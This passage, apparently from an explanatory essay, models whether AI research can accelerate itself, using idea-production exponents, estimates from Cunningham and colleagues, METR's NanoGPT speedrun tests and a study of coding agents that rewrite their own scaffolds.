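If k = 1, λ = 0.5 and A starts at 1, then r values of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to β values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.9 | 8.7 | 49 | 2.6 million |

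With r = 2, the bracket reaches zero at time 4 and A becomes infinite. No real technology can do that, so some other limit must slow its growth before then.

r is hard to estimate from early data because all three curves start with the same growth rate and differ only in how that rate changes, which takes time to show. An analyst also has to estimate k from the same data, which hides the difference further. If k is adjusted so that every curve reaches 2.7 at time 1, the values at time 0.5 are 1.75, 1.65 and 1.60, no more than 10% apart. By time 3, the same curves reach 8.7, 20 and 78.

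### How fast ideas get harder to find

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If λ is 1, research productivity equals kA^(−β), so it falls β times as fast as technology rises. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

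In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that chip research productivity fell 6.8% a year while chip density grew about 35% a year, which gives a β of 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years and β was 3.4, revised to 3.1 in the published version. Chip research therefore had much weaker diminishing returns than the economy as a whole. Its productivity still fell faster because chip companies increased their research so quickly that they used up the easier ideas sooner.

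With λ = 1, these figures imply an r of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole economy. Chip density didn't explode despite an r of 5 because the number of chip researchers did not grow in proportion to density.

The pattern has exceptions. Research productivity rose on one of the two measures for cotton. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling sharply, so ideas can become easier to find for a while.

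λ and β are also hard to estimate separately. When technology and effort both grow exponentially, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology, so the data give r, as the ratio of the two growth rates, but not λ or β. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found a correlation of 0.974 between US productivity and the number of researchers. With a correlation that high, 67 years of data separate the two exponents only about as well as three years in which productivity and the number of researchers varied independently. The study could not reject the possibility that λ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference.

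Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software. The objective they measured was efficiency, meaning how little computation or data a program needs to reach a given level of performance.

| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82 to 2.42 |
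| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only the chess estimate uses a detailed record of progress. Each of the others uses a single figure for average progress over several years and the number of publishing authors as the measure of effort. Most of the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from them whether growth would speed up or slow down if effort rose with efficiency.

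The chess data also show that dividing one growth rate by the other can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of test games its developers ran grew by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. That ratio would equal r only if growth were steady. At those rates, the fitted exponents (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48) imply that efficiency growth was slowing by more than 10% a year, so the full model gives a much lower r.

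*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) likewise reports estimates for language models on both sides of 1, and describes the data on effort and progress as very imperfect. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 for software.

### From better algorithms to more research

Even a precise value of r would not settle whether AI research can accelerate itself, because effort may not rise in proportion to technology. Suppose it rises as A^e instead. The growth rate is then proportional to

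$$A^{\lambda e - \beta} = A^{-\beta(1 - re)}$$

and growth accelerates only if re is above 1. With r = 2 and e = 0.4, it still slows.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure this product for AI. They define A as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. An acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay constant. They split e into two steps, from efficiency to model ability and from model ability to research effort.

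The calculation has three parts:

1. For r, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. Multiplying training compute by e (2.72, the base of natural logarithms) raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. They assume that the same increase in efficiency has the same effect.
3. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

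The third number is the hardest to measure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made software engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey by Anthropic, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required research effort to increase about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

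These figures give an re of about 0.56, which is a substantial feedback but too weak to sustain itself. If β were 1 and only algorithms improved, a tenfold rise in efficiency would cut the growth rate to 10% of its starting value without feedback, but only to 36% with feedback of 0.56.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. The table shows re for three of these estimates, assuming research inputs still triple each year.

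| Yearly gain in efficiency | re if AI quadruples research effort | re if AI doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The tenfold estimate covers every stage of training, while the threefold one covers only pretraining. If the tenfold estimate is right and the fourfold productivity gain is real, the feedback already passes the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

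Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

### Why research might accelerate

The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest gains may be larger. Suppose the first 10 of the 16 points raised research effort by half, and the last 6 brought it to four times its starting level. Each of those last 6 points would then have added about 16% in logarithmic terms, which is just above the threshold, even though the average is well below it.

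There is some evidence for a recent increase. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers in making AI research decisions, the models it released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth suggests that the models have become more valuable to researchers, but compute use doesn't measure research progress.

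Better models also earn money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the loop through algorithms. If the algorithm loop has a strength of 0.56, economic loops worth another 0.44 would be enough to reach the threshold. The economic loops would act more slowly, because companies have to build data centres before they can use them.

This makes acceleration plausible but doesn't show that it has begun. Fast progress in AI is not enough evidence by itself, because companies are also adding researchers and compute. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without those additions.

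### Why it might stop

More capable AI does not directly supply more compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries accounted for about a third of the cost of training models. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how strongly total effort responds to it. Quadrupling researchers' work with everything else fixed would then multiply total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. In the calculation above, this would reduce re from 0.56 to 0.19.

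Experiments could limit progress even more if extra researchers are of little use without compute to test their ideas. One study of how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

Training compute may also limit progress. It has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 to 10 index points a year at 6.5 points per factor of e. A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency would add about 7. Progress might therefore slow considerably if compute stopped growing.

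Better algorithms may also need scale to be useful, since much of the past improvement in algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing. They add that this limit may not hold, since researchers may have focused on algorithms for large runs because compute was growing, and might find better ones for small runs if that growth stopped.

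There could also be a bottleneck like the one in the two-enzyme pathway if AI can improve only part of the training process. If two parts each use half the compute, speeding up one can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. AI research could accelerate for a while, then slow down as the part AI can't improve came to use most of the compute.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. METR tested something similar on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, although this figure is very uncertain.

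METR then had six AI models try to improve an already optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human work continued to produce improvements at higher spending. The test doesn't show where a more capable model would level off, which matters more for a feedback loop between successive models than where these six did.

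According to the METR note, the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming, and a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The acceleration could also be narrower, with AI becoming much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as quickly at other work.

### Coding agents that rewrite their own tools

The growth equation describes a whole field, but a single coding agent can also improve its own scaffold, the software around the language model that includes its tools, tests and instructions. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ask whether an agent can escape diminishing returns by rewriting its scaffold while the model's weights stay frozen.

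Besides their theorem about bounded scores, they prove that if every round adds at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any limit. For example, an agent that gains at least one point per round will gain at least 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds.

Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the same series as in the count of record draws, shrink towards zero, yet their total grows without limit. This case falls between the two that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call a dichotomy, so their claim that an expanding scaffold must level off if its gains shrink holds only if quality has a maximum.

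For an agent with frozen weights, they assume that each model has a ceiling that no scaffold it can build will pass. It follows immediately that the agent levels off at or below that ceiling. They also assume that rewriting the scaffold can extend what the agent can do before it levels off. For example, an agent might write a script for running tests separately and use it in later rounds to check changes that it could not check before. This second assumption is plausible, but the proof does not establish it.

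If both assumptions are right, an agent with frozen weights could improve for a long time, or even improve faster temporarily, before reaching its ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should monitor changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

On a single task, choosing the best answer from a group of agents cannot beat the best answer that any one of them can reach. Across many tasks, the group can still do better than its best member if the agents succeed on different tasks. In tests, 30 agents from one model family varied little in which tasks they succeeded on. There were some tasks that every agent failed, and most of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

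The revision experiments described earlier do not test the central hypothesis about scaffolds. The program also stopped working on a task after solving it, so every solved task counted as zero gain in later rounds.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better test but have not run it. It would use the same model and tasks throughout, run every round even after a success, and compare four scaffolds. The first would give the agent no tools, the second would let it run tests, the third would also let it search code, and the fourth would let it write and keep new tools. The researchers would record the gain per round for each scaffold and the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in many attempts. If that share rose from one scaffold to the next, the later scaffold would have extended what the frozen model could do. If it stayed the same, an auditor who checked only the model would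 have missed nothing on those tasks.
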